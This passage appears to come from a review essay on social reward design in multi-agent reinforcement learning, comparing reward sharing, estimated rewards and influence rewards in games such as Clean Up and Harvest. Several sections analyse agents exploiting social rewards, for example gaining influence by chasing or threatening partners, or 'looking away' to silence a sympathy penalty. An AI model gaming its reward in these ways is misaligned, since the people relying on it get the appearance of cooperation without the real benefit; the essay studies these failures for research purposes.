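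They then compared uniform populations, in which every agent had the same target, with mixed ones, whose targets varied around a mean. The table shows mean collective returns and, in brackets, an equality score that is 1 when all agents earn the same and 0 when one agent earns everything.

| Target angle | HarvestPatch | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0° for all | 588 (0.90) | −10 (0.16) |
| 45° for all | 666 (0.97) | 1 (0.54) |
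| 90° for all | 1,553 (0.29) | 564 (0.41) |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 (0.76) | 1,939 (0.87) |

Agents meet a 45° target when they receive equal shares, however small. In HarvestPatch, agents with this target shared a poor harvest almost equally. Populations with a 90° target earned much more, but most of the reward went to a few agents. Agents could meet this target only if others ate the apples, so a minority specialised in eating, against their own targets.

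The mixed populations did best in Clean Up, and McKee and colleagues credit the variety of targets. But they trained no uniform population at 75°, so the mean of the targets, rather than their variety, could explain much of the advantage. At 45°, where they trained both uniform and mixed populations, mixing raised the return from 666 to 764 in HarvestPatch and from 1 to 6 in Clean Up. They had also tuned the weights on agents with a target of 90°, so the poor results at 45° may partly reflect an unsuitable weight.

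Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) later found, in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, that mixed targets also produce varied behaviour in dilemmas with other incentive structures. In some situations, agents trained to respond to that variety generalised better without further training.

### How much sharing each game needs

These experiments show which weights worked but not how much weight a game requires. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, tried to measure this. Each agent keeps a share $s$ of its own return and splits the rest equally among the other $n-1$ agents, so after the exchange it has

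$$R_i' = sR_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}R_j .$$

The self-interest level is the largest $s$ at which every agent still prefers to cooperate. In the two Prisoner's Dilemmas above, it is 0.6 and about 0.55. At $s = 1/n$, every agent maximises the group's total.

In a Markov game, the level has to be found by training agents. Willis and colleagues first trained selfish agents, then lowered $s$ in stages to find the value at which the group performed close to its best. This was a demanding test because the agents had to unlearn selfish behaviour that was already established.

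They estimated the level at 0.29 to 0.33 in Commons Harvest and 0.25 to 0.29 in Clean Up, each with seven agents. The weight $a$ that an agent has to put on another agent's apple, relative to its own, is therefore between 0.33 and 0.4 in Commons Harvest and between 0.4 and 0.5 in Clean Up. In Commons Harvest, lowering $s$ from 0.33 to 0.29 raised the group's mean return from 295 to 540.

A third game, Externality Mushrooms, needed no reward sharing, and exchanging rewards made the group's results slightly worse. Its designers intended a dilemma between red mushrooms, which reward only the agent that eats them, and other kinds that benefit the group. But eating a mushroom makes more of the same kind grow, so even a selfish agent gains in the long run from eating green ones, which reward everyone.

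The gap between Commons Harvest and Clean Up is less certain than the two ranges suggest. In Clean Up, the mean return was 4,173 at $s = 0.29$ and 4,613 at $s = 0.25$, with a p-value of 0.06 over five training runs. Willis and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.1, but with the more common 0.05, both games would have fallen in the same range. Their results also suggest that a weight can sometimes carry over between games. The best setting for Clean Up, $s = 0.25$, produced a mean return of 510 in Commons Harvest, not significantly below the best result of 540.

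This is a favourable case, because the algorithm and the number of agents stayed the same. Group size matters even within one game. In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four selfish agents sustained the apples in all five runs, but groups of five to seven depleted them. Prior training also matters. Agents that first learned the game alone learned to cooperate at a value of $s$ slightly above the estimated level, though more slowly.

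### Valuing proportional gains

One way to deal with differences in units is to count proportional gains instead of absolute ones. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, have each agent maximise

$$J_i = \mathbb{E}\Big[\log V_i + \alpha \sum_{j \neq i}\log V_j\Big],$$

where $V_j$ is agent $j$'s expected discounted return from the start of the episode. Here $\alpha$ is the weight on others and plays the role of $a$ above. At $\alpha = 1$, every agent tries to maximise the product of all returns, which is equivalent to maximising Nash welfare, a geometric mean that is low when any one agent has little.

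The logarithm gives more weight to gains by agents that are doing badly. During training, each agent's prospective gain is divided by its expected return, so a gain of one apple counts for 1/2 if the agent expects 2 apples and 1/20 if it expects 20. Because $V_j$ is an expected future return, an agent that is cleaning now does not count as poor if it is expected to eat later, whereas penalties based on running totals count only past rewards. But to calculate this objective, each agent needs an estimate of every other agent's future return.

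Doubling one agent's payoffs adds the same constant to its logarithm in every outcome, so it changes nobody's choices. This solves the problem of units. Xu and colleagues show that mutual cooperation in a two-agent dilemma becomes an equilibrium when

$$\alpha \geq \frac{\log T - \log R}{\log R - \log S},$$

where $T$ is the payoff for defecting alone, $R$ the payoff for mutual cooperation and $S$ the payoff for cooperating alone. Without the logarithms, this is the calculation that gave 2/3 earlier.

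The formula requires positive payoffs, and in the example $S$ is 0. Adding 1 to every payoff gives a threshold of about 0.29, while adding 10 gives about 0.55. Neither change would affect a selfish agent's choices. So the designer no longer has to choose the units but does have to choose the zero point. In Escape Room, where an agent that pulls the lever gets −1, the objective is undefined until the designer adds a constant. The threshold still depends on the temptation to defect. With 1 added to every payoff, raising the lone defector's original payoff from 5 to 5.5 moves the threshold from 0.29 to 0.35.

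Xu and colleagues tested the objective in Clean Up with seven agents, using a variant of PPO. At $\alpha = 1$, groups ended up eating about 120 apples per episode, compared with about 40 for groups that maximised the plain sum of returns, where only two agents learned to harvest. Yet 1 was the worst of the $\alpha$ values they tried with this algorithm, and 0.7 was the best. With a second algorithm, the best value was 0.5, though training was too unstable for the difference to mean much.

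These results come from one game with short episodes of 100 steps. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the game has too little competition for apples to create real scarcity, and they have no proof that learning converges to an equilibrium. The objective may be a better starting point in a new game, but nobody has shown that its weight can stay fixed there.

### Choosing whose rewards count

All these preferences treat the other agents alike. In *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, Gao and Ventresca (2026) instead place agents on a network and add only certain neighbours' rewards to each agent's own. An agent counts all its direct neighbours in one version, only those that form a triangle of connections with it in another, and those on the shortest path to the network's most central agent in the last. Each neighbour that counts has a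 weight of 1 in both Harvest and Clean Up.

The choice of which neighbours to count determined which agents cleaned. When agents counted all direct neighbours in a star-shaped network, the central agent's objective included its own reward only once alongside four other agents' rewards, and it cleaned full-time in all five Clean Up runs. When agents counted neighbours on the path to the most central agent, that agent harvested and did almost no cleaning. With triangles, some members cleaned and others harvested, while agents outside the triangle took apples without cleaning.

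Gao and Ventresca also compared how much of the reward went to agents that bridge separate parts of the network. For a given network, the three preferences ranked in the same order on this measure in Harvest and Clean Up. Gao and Ventresca describe the model as "robust and environmentally invariant". Because they kept the weights fixed, the matching order is some evidence that the preferences have similar effects on who benefits in different games. It is weaker evidence of task transfer, because they were not trying to resolve the dilemmas. In Harvest, the central agent of the star network learned to protect the apples with its punishment beam in only two of five runs.

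### Doing without a tuned weight

A designer could avoid tuning by giving every agent's reward equal weight. With $a = 1$, an agent cooperates in both Prisoner's Dilemmas above, and the same weight works in any game where cooperating always raises the total. Equal weighting still requires comparable units, or a meaningful zero if the designer uses logarithms, and someone has to decide which agents to include.

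Learning is the harder problem, because agents that weight everyone's reward equally all receive the group's total, which makes it difficult to tell whose action earned the reward. In both of Willis and colleagues' dilemmas, agents that kept more of their own reward did better than agents trained on the group's total, and the groups in Xu and colleagues' experiment did better with $\alpha$ below 1. So the weight both makes cooperation worthwhile and keeps each agent's reward closely tied to its own actions. In games simple enough to solve, theory could show what weight makes cooperation worthwhile without trial and error, but how closely the reward needs to follow an agent's own actions depends on the learner. A preference with no weight to tune would need some other way to isolate an agent's contribution, as the difference reward does when the designer can calculate the counterfactual.

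Retuning a preference in each new game is useful, but it does not count as task transfer, because only the formula carries over and the designer chooses the weight by looking at results in the new game. McKee and colleagues used separate weights for HarvestPatch and Clean Up, so it is unclear whether either weight would have worked in both. A fixed rule for setting the weight could count as transfer if it used only information available before training, such as the payoffs. Willis and colleagues' procedure requires training in the new game, with nine stages of 18 million steps each, repeated five times. By the end, the designer has already trained cooperative agents in that game.

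## Judging how others are doing without seeing their rewards

Most of the preferences in the previous section take other agents' rewards as an input. A designer can copy these rewards from one agent to another in a simulator, but not between cars from different manufacturers. Success in simulation therefore doesn't show that agents could learn to cooperate without seeing each other's rewards. Mohamed and colleagues tested whether agents can instead estimate those rewards from their own experience.

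### Using one's own rewards as a guide

During training, each agent receives a record of what every agent observed and did, but it receives only its own rewards. It uses its own part of the record to fit a reward model $f_i$, which predicts a reward from an observation, an action and the next observation. It then applies this model to what happened to another agent $j$:

$$\hat r_{ij} = f_i(o_j, a_j, o'_j),$$

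where $o_j$ and $a_j$ are what agent $j$ observed and did on a given step, and $o'_j$ is what it observed next. The result is the reward agent $i$ would expect in agent $j$'s place, so Mohamed and colleagues call the method self-reference. Each observation is centred on the agent that makes it, so another agent eating an apple looks to the model like agent $i$ eating one. If all agents get the same reward for the same events, the estimate should be close to agent $j$'s actual reward.

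An agent that settles into cleaning stops eating apples, so its model could forget how much reward an apple gives. Each agent therefore stores up to 2,048 of its own past steps with a non-zero reward and keeps training the model on them. The social term stays off for the first 20,000 steps while the model learns.

The agent adds its estimates into fading running totals $e_{ij}$, just as Hughes and colleagues did with true rewards. These totals make an agent that has just cleaned the river look poor, even if it is about to eat. An optional look-ahead corrects for this:

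$$x_{ij}^t = e_{ij}^t + w\gamma V_i(o_j^{t+1}), \qquad w = \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma\lambda}.$$

$V_i$ is agent $i$'s critic, the part of the learner that predicts future return, applied to agent $j$'s situation. The factor $w$ puts the predicted return on the same scale as the running total of past rewards. For an agent that earns $r$ on every step, the running total approaches $r/(1-\gamma\lambda)$ and the predicted return is $r/(1-\gamma)$, which $w$ converts to $r/(1-\gamma\lambda)$.

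One version of the method puts these estimates into an ordinary social preference, such as benevolence or inequity aversion, and adds the result to the agent's reward. The other version leaves the reward alone and changes the policy update. PPO makes an action more likely when events after it go better than the critic predicted. In the update version, agent $i$ also calculates how much better than predicted things went for each other agent, starting from

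$$\hat\delta_{ij}^t = \hat r_{ij}^t + \gamma V_i(o_j^{t+1}) - V_i(o_j^t)$$

and adding the discounted values from later steps. A benevolent agent adds a multiple of the others' average score to its own. When it pulls the lever in Escape Room, its own score is poor, but agents at the door do better than predicted, so pulling still gets credit. If its action made no difference to the others, their scores cancel out over many updates and add only noise.

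Strictly speaking, the update version is not a social reward, because the agent isn't maximising a fixed objective that includes the other agents. A designer therefore can't check for exploitation by comparing the designed reward with the outcome, and has to judge from the outcome alone.

In both versions, the training record still includes what the other agents observed, which would be hard to get outside a simulator. A car manufacturer, for example, would have to reconstruct it from its own car's sensors. This matters less in the main experiments, because every agent sees the whole map. After training, each policy acts only on its own agent's observations.

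### How the estimates compared with true rewards

Mohamed and colleagues trained groups of five agents in Escape Room and Clean Up and groups of seven in Commons Harvest. They tuned each method on three random seeds, then used the chosen settings to train new agents from scratch on eight new seeds. They compared self-referenced agents with selfish agents and with agents that received everyone's true rewards.

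Selfish agents get nothing in Escape Room. Inequity-averse agents reached the maximum of 17 with both true and estimated rewards, and benevolent agents using estimates in the policy update averaged 15.7. But only three of the 16 self-referenced variants reached 90% of the maximum. Agents that never get through the door never experience the reward of 10, so their models can't estimate it when another agent gets it. Without the look-ahead, benevolent agents with estimates in their rewards earned nothing.

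The table gives results for the other two games, using the settings that Mohamed and colleagues selected for collective return. Each cell shows the collective return, the Nash welfare and the return of the poorest agent.

| Agents | Clean Up | Commons Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 248 / 37 / 5 | 211 / 30 / 28 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 1,530 / 70 / 0 | 657 / 6 / 1 |
| Benevolent, estimates in reward | 1,512 / 85 / 0 | −1,604 / 15 / −522 |
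| Benevolent, estimates in update | 1,286 / 214 / 83 | 416 / 36 / 9 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 964 / 178 / 96 | −1,935 / 0 / −771 |
| Inequity-averse, estimates in reward with look-ahead | 1,353 / 270 / 252 | 271 / 15 / 0 |

In Clean Up, benevolent agents earned almost the same total whether their rewards included other agents' true rewards or estimates of them, and in both groups the poorest agent got nothing. So the estimates were good enough to replace the true rewards, but they also reproduced the unequal division. With true rewards, the richest agent ate a third of the apples and did almost no cleaning, while the two poorest did 96% of it.

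The inequity-averse agents with estimates produced about 12% less than the benevolent agents with true rewards, but their Nash welfare was 270, compared with 70. Their poorest agent's return was 252, close to the average of 271. The two poorest did 51% of the cleaning, whereas an equal split among all five would have given them 40%.

The groups in this comparison differ in their preference as well as in the source of the rewards. When both groups were inequity-averse, agents using estimates still did better than agents using true rewards, and Mohamed and colleagues suspect that the true rewards cause the problem. An agent that has just eaten looks far ahead of one that is cleaning, so a strong penalty for being ahead discourages eating. But estimates of past rewards create the same false gap. Only the self-referenced agents in the table had the look-ahead, which roughly doubled their production.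 Without it, they would have produced less than the agents with true rewards.

Group size complicates this explanation. With seven agents and settings chosen for Nash welfare, inequity-averse groups that used estimates produced 1,069 apples without the look-ahead and 1,006 with it, while groups that used true rewards produced 345. With three agents, groups that used true rewards did better, by 820 to 664. Mohamed and colleagues tuned the weights separately in each case and say they have not isolated the cause.

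Small tuning samples also make the rankings uncertain. One setting with true rewards and a social value orientation was chosen for its Nash welfare on the tuning seeds. On new seeds, it produced 1,710 apples, more than any setting in the table, but its poorest agent got nothing.

In Commons Harvest, true rewards gave benevolent agents a clear advantage in total return, but about 560 of the 657 points went to one agent. Benevolent agents that used estimates of how others were doing in the policy update still earned twice as much as selfish agents as a group, and they ate their apples at step 195 on average, compared with step 46 for selfish agents. When an agent strips a patch, its critic assigns lower values to the other agents' positions, which lowers their scores and reduces the credit given to the action.

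The gain in Nash welfare over selfish agents, from 30 to 36, is weak evidence that the social preference helped. Mohamed and colleagues also trained agents whose own rewards were rescaled, with no information about anyone else, and these had the highest Nash welfare in the game, 42.

Reward estimation was also harder in Harvest. The model used image features that the policy had learned for choosing actions, and the penalty of 50 for being hit by a beam dominated what the model learned. The groups with negative averages lost their points in beam fights, and the 95% intervals around those averages extend more than 4,500 points in each direction.

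### Taking turns at the lever

Agents in Escape Room can share the penalty for pulling the lever fairly only by taking turns, but in every group that learned to escape, the same three agents kept pulling it. A benevolent preference can't correct this, because it depends only on the others' average gain.

Mohamed and colleagues added a ledger in which each agent keeps a running average of everyone's estimated returns over past episodes. An agent that has been ahead gets less credit for further gains. The ledger takes effect only after some agent begins to earn a positive return, because discounting the first gains prevented cooperation from starting.

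With the ledger, five inequity-averse agents shared the lever on all eight seeds. The poorest agent gained 1.27 per episode on average instead of losing 1, but the group's total fell from 17 to 13.1. The agents had learned to share the role without learning whose turn it was. Each pulled on the first step with probability 0.35, and if they chose independently, exactly three would pull with probability

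$$\binom{5}{3}(0.35)^3(0.65)^2 \approx 0.18,$$

which matches the observed frequency. For benevolent agents with the same ledger, replacing the private estimates with one shared ledger of true returns made almost no difference, so better estimates would probably not recover the lost reward. The agents lacked a way to agree on who should pull next.

### Seeing only part of the map

In another experiment, each agent saw only a 15-by-15 window around itself. During training it still received the other agents' observations, but these could show parts of the map that it had never seen from those agents' positions.

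The policy-update version still worked well with a partial view. In Clean Up, benevolent agents using it produced about 1,280 apples, roughly as many as with the full view, and 1,725 when Mohamed and colleagues gave them a memory. Benevolent agents with true rewards produced more, about 1,900 without memory and 2,196 with it, but the poorest agent again got nothing.

With the full view, inequity-averse agents whose rewards included estimates of other agents' rewards divided the apples most evenly. With the small window and no memory, they ate nothing, although their estimates still had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the true values. The look-ahead caused this failure, since removing it raised production from zero to 111 apples, and adding it to agents with true rewards cut their production from 573 to zero.

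The critic had to value situations unlike those it had learned from, and inequity-averse agents reacted to its errors as if they were real inequality. So the component that helped most with the full view failed with the small window, even though the task and the preference stayed the same. These agents had been retuned and retrained for the small window, so this was a failure to learn under the new conditions, a more basic problem than a trained policy failing to transfer.

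### How sympathy can switch off

The agents in these experiments could not avoid judging one another, because the training program gave them every agent's record and scored all of it. An agent that judged others only from its own observations could increase its social reward by looking away. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, describes this problem in human sympathy in *Social drives 1* (2025).

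Byrnes treats the brain as a reinforcement learner. In his earlier *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he compares innate drives, such as the drive to avoid pain, to a reward function. He proposes that a single brain circuit produces several social rewards, depending on whether the observer sees another person as a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about the observer. His "Sympathy Reward" makes the observer feel good when friends or admired people seem happy and bad when they seem to suffer. His "Approval Reward" makes the observer feel good when those people seem to think well of the observer.

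In the notation used above, Sympathy Reward is roughly

$$F_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,\hat x_{ij},$$

where $\hat x_{ij}$ is how well person $j$ seems to be doing and $w_{ij}$ is how much that person counts. The designer of a social preference usually fixes the weights. In Byrnes's account, they change with the observer's perceptions. A person whom the observer isn't thinking about, or doesn't viscerally see as a person, has a weight of zero. Someone who seems unimportant has a small one. For an enemy the weight is negative, so that the enemy's suffering feels good. Sympathy also fails if the observer wrongly believes that the other person is doing well.

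People have a motive to cause these failures, since a friend's suffering is unpleasant and looking away stops the feeling. They can also persuade themselves that the sufferer is an enemy, or is really fine. This is reward exploitation, since the other person's situation doesn't improve.

A stronger social reward could make this worse. Suppose helping reduces the agent's reward by 1 but removes 80% of a social penalty $d$, while looking away reduces it by 2 but removes the whole penalty. The net gain is $0.8d - 1$ from helping and $d - 2$ from looking away, so the agent helps if $d$ is between 1.25 and 5 but looks away if $d$ is larger. Byrnes makes a similar point in the comments on *Social drives 2* (2025). A person might pick up one piece of litter in a park but leave if there is a dumpster's worth, and he suggests that overwhelming distress can likewise lead people to shut others out.

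Byrnes thinks Approval Reward is part of why people help others, because it is pleasant to imagine being admired for one's compassion. But the desire for approval also leads people to claim credit, hide problems and flatter. People can give themselves a faint version of the reward just by imagining how they look to others, which he guesses they may do thousands of times a day.

A reward that responds to thoughts may still have an advantage over one that responds only to visible behaviour. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes argues that an agent cannot distinguish being punished for stealing from being punished for getting caught. If the reward responds only to visible behaviour, the agent may learn to steal unseen. By contrast, a person who imagines a friend's disapproval can feel bad about a theft that nobody will discover.

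Byrnes's account is a hypothesis about people, and he says the neuron groups he proposes for friends and enemies are not yet known to science. A reader commenting on *Social drives 1* also challenges the idea that seeing someone as an enemy reverses sympathy, citing a survey in Afghanistan in which 65% of respondents said they would save a surrendering enemy combatant who had killed someone close to them. The survey doesn't settle the question, since people may spare an enemy out of principle or for approval, and may not act as they say they would. The calculation above doesn't depend on the neuroscience, though. Any agent that can control what its social reward measures may find it easier to change the measurement than to help.

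### Agents that want different things

Self-reference also has trouble with agents that are fully visible but have different preferences. Mohamed and colleagues note that people tend to assume that others share their preferences and to adjust too little from their own perspective. Byrnes describes the same error in sympathy, when someone wants another person to be in a situation that only the sympathiser would enjoy.

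Mohamed and colleagues tested a mild form of the problem. In Clean Up, they made apples worth 2 to two of the five agents and 1 to the rest, and kept the settings they had chosen when all agents valued apples equally. Self-referenced agents again divided the return more evenly than agents with true rewards, and the total return was similar. Compared with true rewards, self-referencing raised the poorest agent's return from 1 to 101 with a benevolent preference, from 117 to 224 with inequity aversion, and from 16 to 121 with a social value orientation.

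In every group, the agents that valued apples at 2 ate about as many as the others and ended up with about twice the return. Because even the agents with true rewards didn't act on this difference in taste, these results don't show that agents can safely ignore such differences.

Suppose two agents each eat 100 apples, worth 1 each to the first agent and 2 each to the second. With self-reference, the first agent counts 100 for both and the second counts 200 for both, so neither sees a gap. With true rewards, both see 100 against 200. A strong penalty for being ahead should then make the second agent eat less, whereas an agent that adds up both rewards should let the second agent eat more. To test whether self-reference misleads agents, the designer first has to decide which of these responses is right and confirm that agents with true rewards show it. Mohamed and colleagues suggest testing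 inequity-averse agents with true rewards and a strong penalty for being ahead. The settings they reused had only a weak penalty.

The test was also mild because every agent still wanted apples. The estimates were the wrong size, but their sign was right, and cleaning the river helped everyone. Mohamed and colleagues argue that agents can cooperate without recovering one another's exact rewards, and errors that leave the sign unchanged support that argument. In the earlier Escape Room example, with two agents at the lever and two at the door, a benevolent fifth agent gains by pulling when its weight on the others' average reward exceeds 0.2. If it estimates the reward for leaving at 5 instead of 10, the threshold rises to 0.4, but an agent with a weight of 1 still pulls.

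But if it estimates that reward at zero, no weight makes pulling worthwhile. This could happen if the agents get rewards from different events. Suppose one agent wants apples and the other wants only berries. The first agent's model gives no value to the berries the second one eats, but it does give value to any apples. A benevolent apple-eater could earn a high social reward by steering its partner towards apples the partner has no use for, and it would lose no social reward by destroying the berries. A larger weight would only strengthen this behaviour.

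Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge that a model of an agent's own reward can't handle such cases. They suggest that an agent could start by assuming that others share its tastes, then correct that assumption by watching what they choose. This would combine self-reference with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour. A designer could also reward the agent for preserving others' options, so that it wouldn't need to know whether its partner would choose apples or berries.

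## Rewarding influence over others and the options left to them

An agent rewarded only for apples may be unable to work out what a berry is worth to its partner, but it can often see what its partner does and where its partner can go. Some social rewards use only this information, such as a reward for changing what others do or for leaving them more options. Because these rewards don't depend on anyone's payoffs, a designer could in principle use the same formula in any game. But an agent can change its partner's behaviour or give it more options without making the partner better off.

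### The influence reward

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed rewarding an agent for its effect on other agents' actions. Suppose agent $i$ acts, and agent $j$ sees this before choosing its own action. Agent $j$'s policy gives a probability to each thing it might do. The training program recalculates these probabilities for other actions that agent $i$ could have taken, and averages them according to how likely agent $i$ was to take each one. The average describes how agent $j$ would behave if it didn't know what agent $i$ had done. The influence reward measures how far agent $j$'s actual probabilities are from this average:

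$$c_i = \sum_{j \neq i} D_{KL}\Big[\,p(a_j \mid a_i, s_j)\,\Big\|\,\sum_{\tilde a_i} p(a_j \mid \tilde a_i, s_j)\,p(\tilde a_i \mid s_j)\Big].$$

Here $a_i$ is the action agent $i$ took, $\tilde a_i$ is an action it might have taken, and $s_j$ is what agent $j$ observes. $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Agent $i$ maximises a weighted sum of its task reward and $c_i$.

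The influence reward, averaged over agent $i$'s actions, equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which is how much knowing one agent's action reduces uncertainty about the other's. Jaques and colleagues expected the reward to encourage coordination, because agents that coordinate have to respond to each other.

### Helping and chasing earn the same reward

Suppose agent A moves left or right with equal probability, and agent B always moves in the same direction as A. When A moves left, B's probability of moving left is 1, compared with an average of 0.5 over A's two possible moves. A's influence is therefore $\ln(1/0.5) = \ln 2$, or about 0.69. The influence is the same whether A is leading B to apples or chasing B across the map, because the formula includes B's probabilities but not how well B is doing.

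Now suppose there are more apples on the right, and A goes right 90% of the time. Its influence is $\ln(1/0.9)$, or about 0.11, when it goes right and $\ln(1/0.1)$, or about 2.30, when it goes left. The average falls to

$$0.9 \times 0.11 + 0.1 \times 2.30 \approx 0.33.$$

If A always went right, its influence reward would be zero, even though B would still follow it anywhere. In this example, the reward works like a bonus for acting at random.

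The loss depends on the weight of the influence reward. If going right is worth one more apple and the weight is $\beta$, A does best by going right with probability $1/(1+e^{-1/\beta})$. It goes right almost every time with a weight of 0.15, but only 60% of the time with a weight of 2.5. Jaques and colleagues used weights close to both values.

### The experiments in Clean Up and Harvest

Jaques and colleagues trained groups of five agents in three versions of the method. In the basic version, some agents received the influence reward and acted before the others, and the training program read the other agents' policies directly. The second version rewarded agents for influencing others through messages. In the third, decentralised version, each agent learned to predict the others' next actions from what it could see and used these predictions to estimate its influence, without access to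 the others' policies or rewards.

The table shows collective returns, including the results that Hughes and colleagues had reported for inequity aversion.

| Agents | Clean Up | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity-averse | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, basic | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, decentralised | 392 | 588 |

All three versions beat selfish agents in both games, but none beat inequity aversion in both. The decentralised version did best in Clean Up and worst of the three in Harvest. Jaques and colleagues tuned the weight separately for each game (0.62 in Clean Up and 2.52 in Harvest for the decentralised version), so these results don't show that a fixed influence reward transfers between tasks.

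The Harvest results leave out runs in which an agent never learned to collect apples. Those runs had very high collective returns because the apples lasted longer with one fewer harvester. The influence agents still did best when Jaques and colleagues multiplied collective return by a measure of equality.

In one successful Clean Up group, the agent with the influence reward stood still unless it was going for an apple. Another agent, which could see only part of the map, could tell from these movements whether there were apples out of sight. This helped the other agent, but the influence reward would have been just as high if the movements had misled that agent, as long as it kept responding to them.

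Jaques and colleagues also built a small test in which one agent starts inside a closed box and the other can open it. Selfish agents never opened the box, while agents with the influence reward opened it in 88% of episodes. Opening the box earned a high influence reward because it changed what the other agent did next. Shutting a free agent in the box could earn a reward for the same reason, but the agents in this test could not do that.

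### What made influence useful

Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may be able to influence others in uncooperative ways. Such influence is harder in the version where agents send each other messages. Each agent has one policy for messages and another for actions, and only the message policy receives the influence reward. Listeners choose their actions to maximise task reward, so they can learn to ignore messages that don't help them. In Clean Up, the message policy worked best with no task reward.

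The results fit this explanation. Across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, agents that were influenced more by messages also tended to earn more task reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Clean Up and 0.34 in Harvest. But Jaques and colleagues point out that the explanation depends on agents meeting repeatedly. A speaker that lies loses influence once its listeners learn to ignore it, which they can't do in a single meeting.

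A listener may also have good reason to respond to a threat. In both games, agents can fine one another with the punishment beam, so a message that reliably came before a shot would be worth heeding. Using separate policies for messages and actions also gives some protection here, because the influence reward doesn't train the agent to fire. If a single policy controlled both, the agent could earn the influence reward by making threats and carrying them out.

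Other choices kept the agents focused on the task. In the basic version, Jaques and colleagues raised the weight of the influence reward gradually over at least 20 million steps. They also selected settings by collective return, which screens out weights that lead agents to seek influence at the group's expense. In the decentralised version, an agent was rewarded only for influencing agents it could see, because its predictions about them were more accurate. This gives agents a reason to stay close together even when the task doesn't require it.

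### Signs of trouble in later experiments

van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2022), in *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions*, found that the influence reward did badly in three cooperative tasks. In each task, a speaker knows which landmark is the target and sends messages to a listener, which has to reach it. In the simplest task, agents with the influence reward ended up at an average distance of 0.72 from the target, compared with 0.22 for agents without a social reward. They also ended up furthest from the target in the other two tasks.

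van der Heiden and colleagues suggest that the influence reward interfered with the best strategy, since it requires varied actions even after the agents have found a good solution. This would be the cost of unpredictability in the example above. But they don't report how randomly these agents acted. The agents without a social reward also used a centralised training method, while the influence agents used a decentralised one, so the training method could explain some of the gap. The experiment provides no evidence that agents chased or obstructed one another to gain influence.

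*Social Motivation for Modelling Other Agents under Partial Observability in Decentralised Training* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2023) describes a different kind of reward exploitation. An agent that has to predict what it will see can make prediction easier by going somewhere without other agents. It then predicts an unchanging scene well but learns nothing about its partners. To prevent this, Nguyen and colleagues reward an agent for keeping others in view, and increase the reward when the agent predicts their actions poorly or its task return falls.

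In a game with two agents that guide each other to landmarks, the new method produced an average team reward of −16.64, compared with −17.18 for the influence reward and −17.39 for agents that modelled their partners without any social reward. However, the new reward could encourage an agent to follow a partner that would do better alone.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested the method in a foraging game with partners that ranged from selfish to altruistic. The method never lowered the average reward of the agent or its partner. This is encouraging for transfer to other partners, but the method trains agents with a fixed set of partners, so the result doesn't show how agents would do with unfamiliar ones.

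### Influence compared with reward sharing

A method that doesn't need other agents' rewards has an advantage only if it works well enough without them. *From Centralized to Self-Supervised* (Xiang, Cross and colleagues, 2023) compared agents with and without access to others' rewards, using groups of five in Clean Up and Harvest. Some agents saw one another's rewards and had a target social value orientation. Others relied on their own observations and received either the influence reward or a curiosity reward, which an agent gets for reaching situations it predicts poorly.

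In Clean Up, the groups whose agents saw one another's rewards clearly did better than the rest. Rewarding agents for influencing others worked about as well as rewarding them for curiosity, and both were only slightly better than no added reward. Groups that cleaned more earned more, with a correlation of 0.88. The curious groups and the best groups that saw one another's rewards both had three agents that mainly cleaned and two that mainly ate, but the agents in the latter were better at their roles.

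In Harvest, the gap between reward sharing and the other methods was small. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to every agent having an incentive to preserve the apples, although Hughes and colleagues had treated the game as a social dilemma. Reward sharing also didn't transfer between games without retuning, since the best average target angle in mixed populations was 75° in Clean Up and 15° in Harvest.

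This comparison may underestimate the influence reward. Xiang and colleagues trained for at most one million steps, far fewer than Jaques and colleagues used just to phase in the reward in their basic version. Xiang and colleagues also used the same test episodes to choose the best stage of training and to report results, which could inflate the results of any of the methods. The results are good evidence that influence is a poor substitute for reward sharing when training is short, but weaker evidence about longer training.

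### Weighting influence by the other agent's reward

A designer could fix the formula's indifference to harm by taking the other agent's reward into account. Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues (2025), in *PIMAEX*, combine three terms:

$$F_i = \sum_{j \neq i}\big[\,w_1 P_{ij} + w_2 P_{ij}\, r_j + w_3 V_{ij}\,\big].$$

$P_{ij}$ is agent $i$'s influence on agent $j$'s policy, as in the original reward, and $r_j$ is agent $j$'s reward. $V_{ij}$ is the return agent $j$ expects after receiving agent $i$'s message, minus the average it would expect after other messages. The $w$s are weights.

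In the earlier example, suppose B gets a reward of 1 when A leads it to an apple and −1 when A chases it. Multiplying influence by B's reward gives A 0.69 for leading and −0.69 for chasing, so A is no longer rewarded for harming B.

But the product can still reward A for making B worse off. Suppose A's message leads B to a patch where it earns 1, when it would have earned 3 elsewhere. B's reward is positive, so A gets 0.69. The value term $V_{ij}$ avoids this because it compares the two outcomes and gives $1 - 3 = -2$. But it relies on B's predictions, so a message that raises B's expectations without raising its return would still earn A a reward until those predictions improve.

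Kölle and colleagues tested each term separately in a game with four agents. An agent can consume an item for a reward of 1, or explore, which earns nothing immediately but can eventually increase everyone's production. Exploration is guaranteed to succeed only when at least two agents explore at once. All the agents with a social term also had a curiosity reward, and $r_j$ included both the other agent's task reward and its curiosity reward.

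Weighting influence by the other agent's reward produced the highest total return, and all three terms did better than curiosity alone. However, agents explored most when they were rewarded for influence regardless of the other agent's reward. The groups with the highest return again divided the work unequally, with two of the four agents mostly consuming and rarely exploring.

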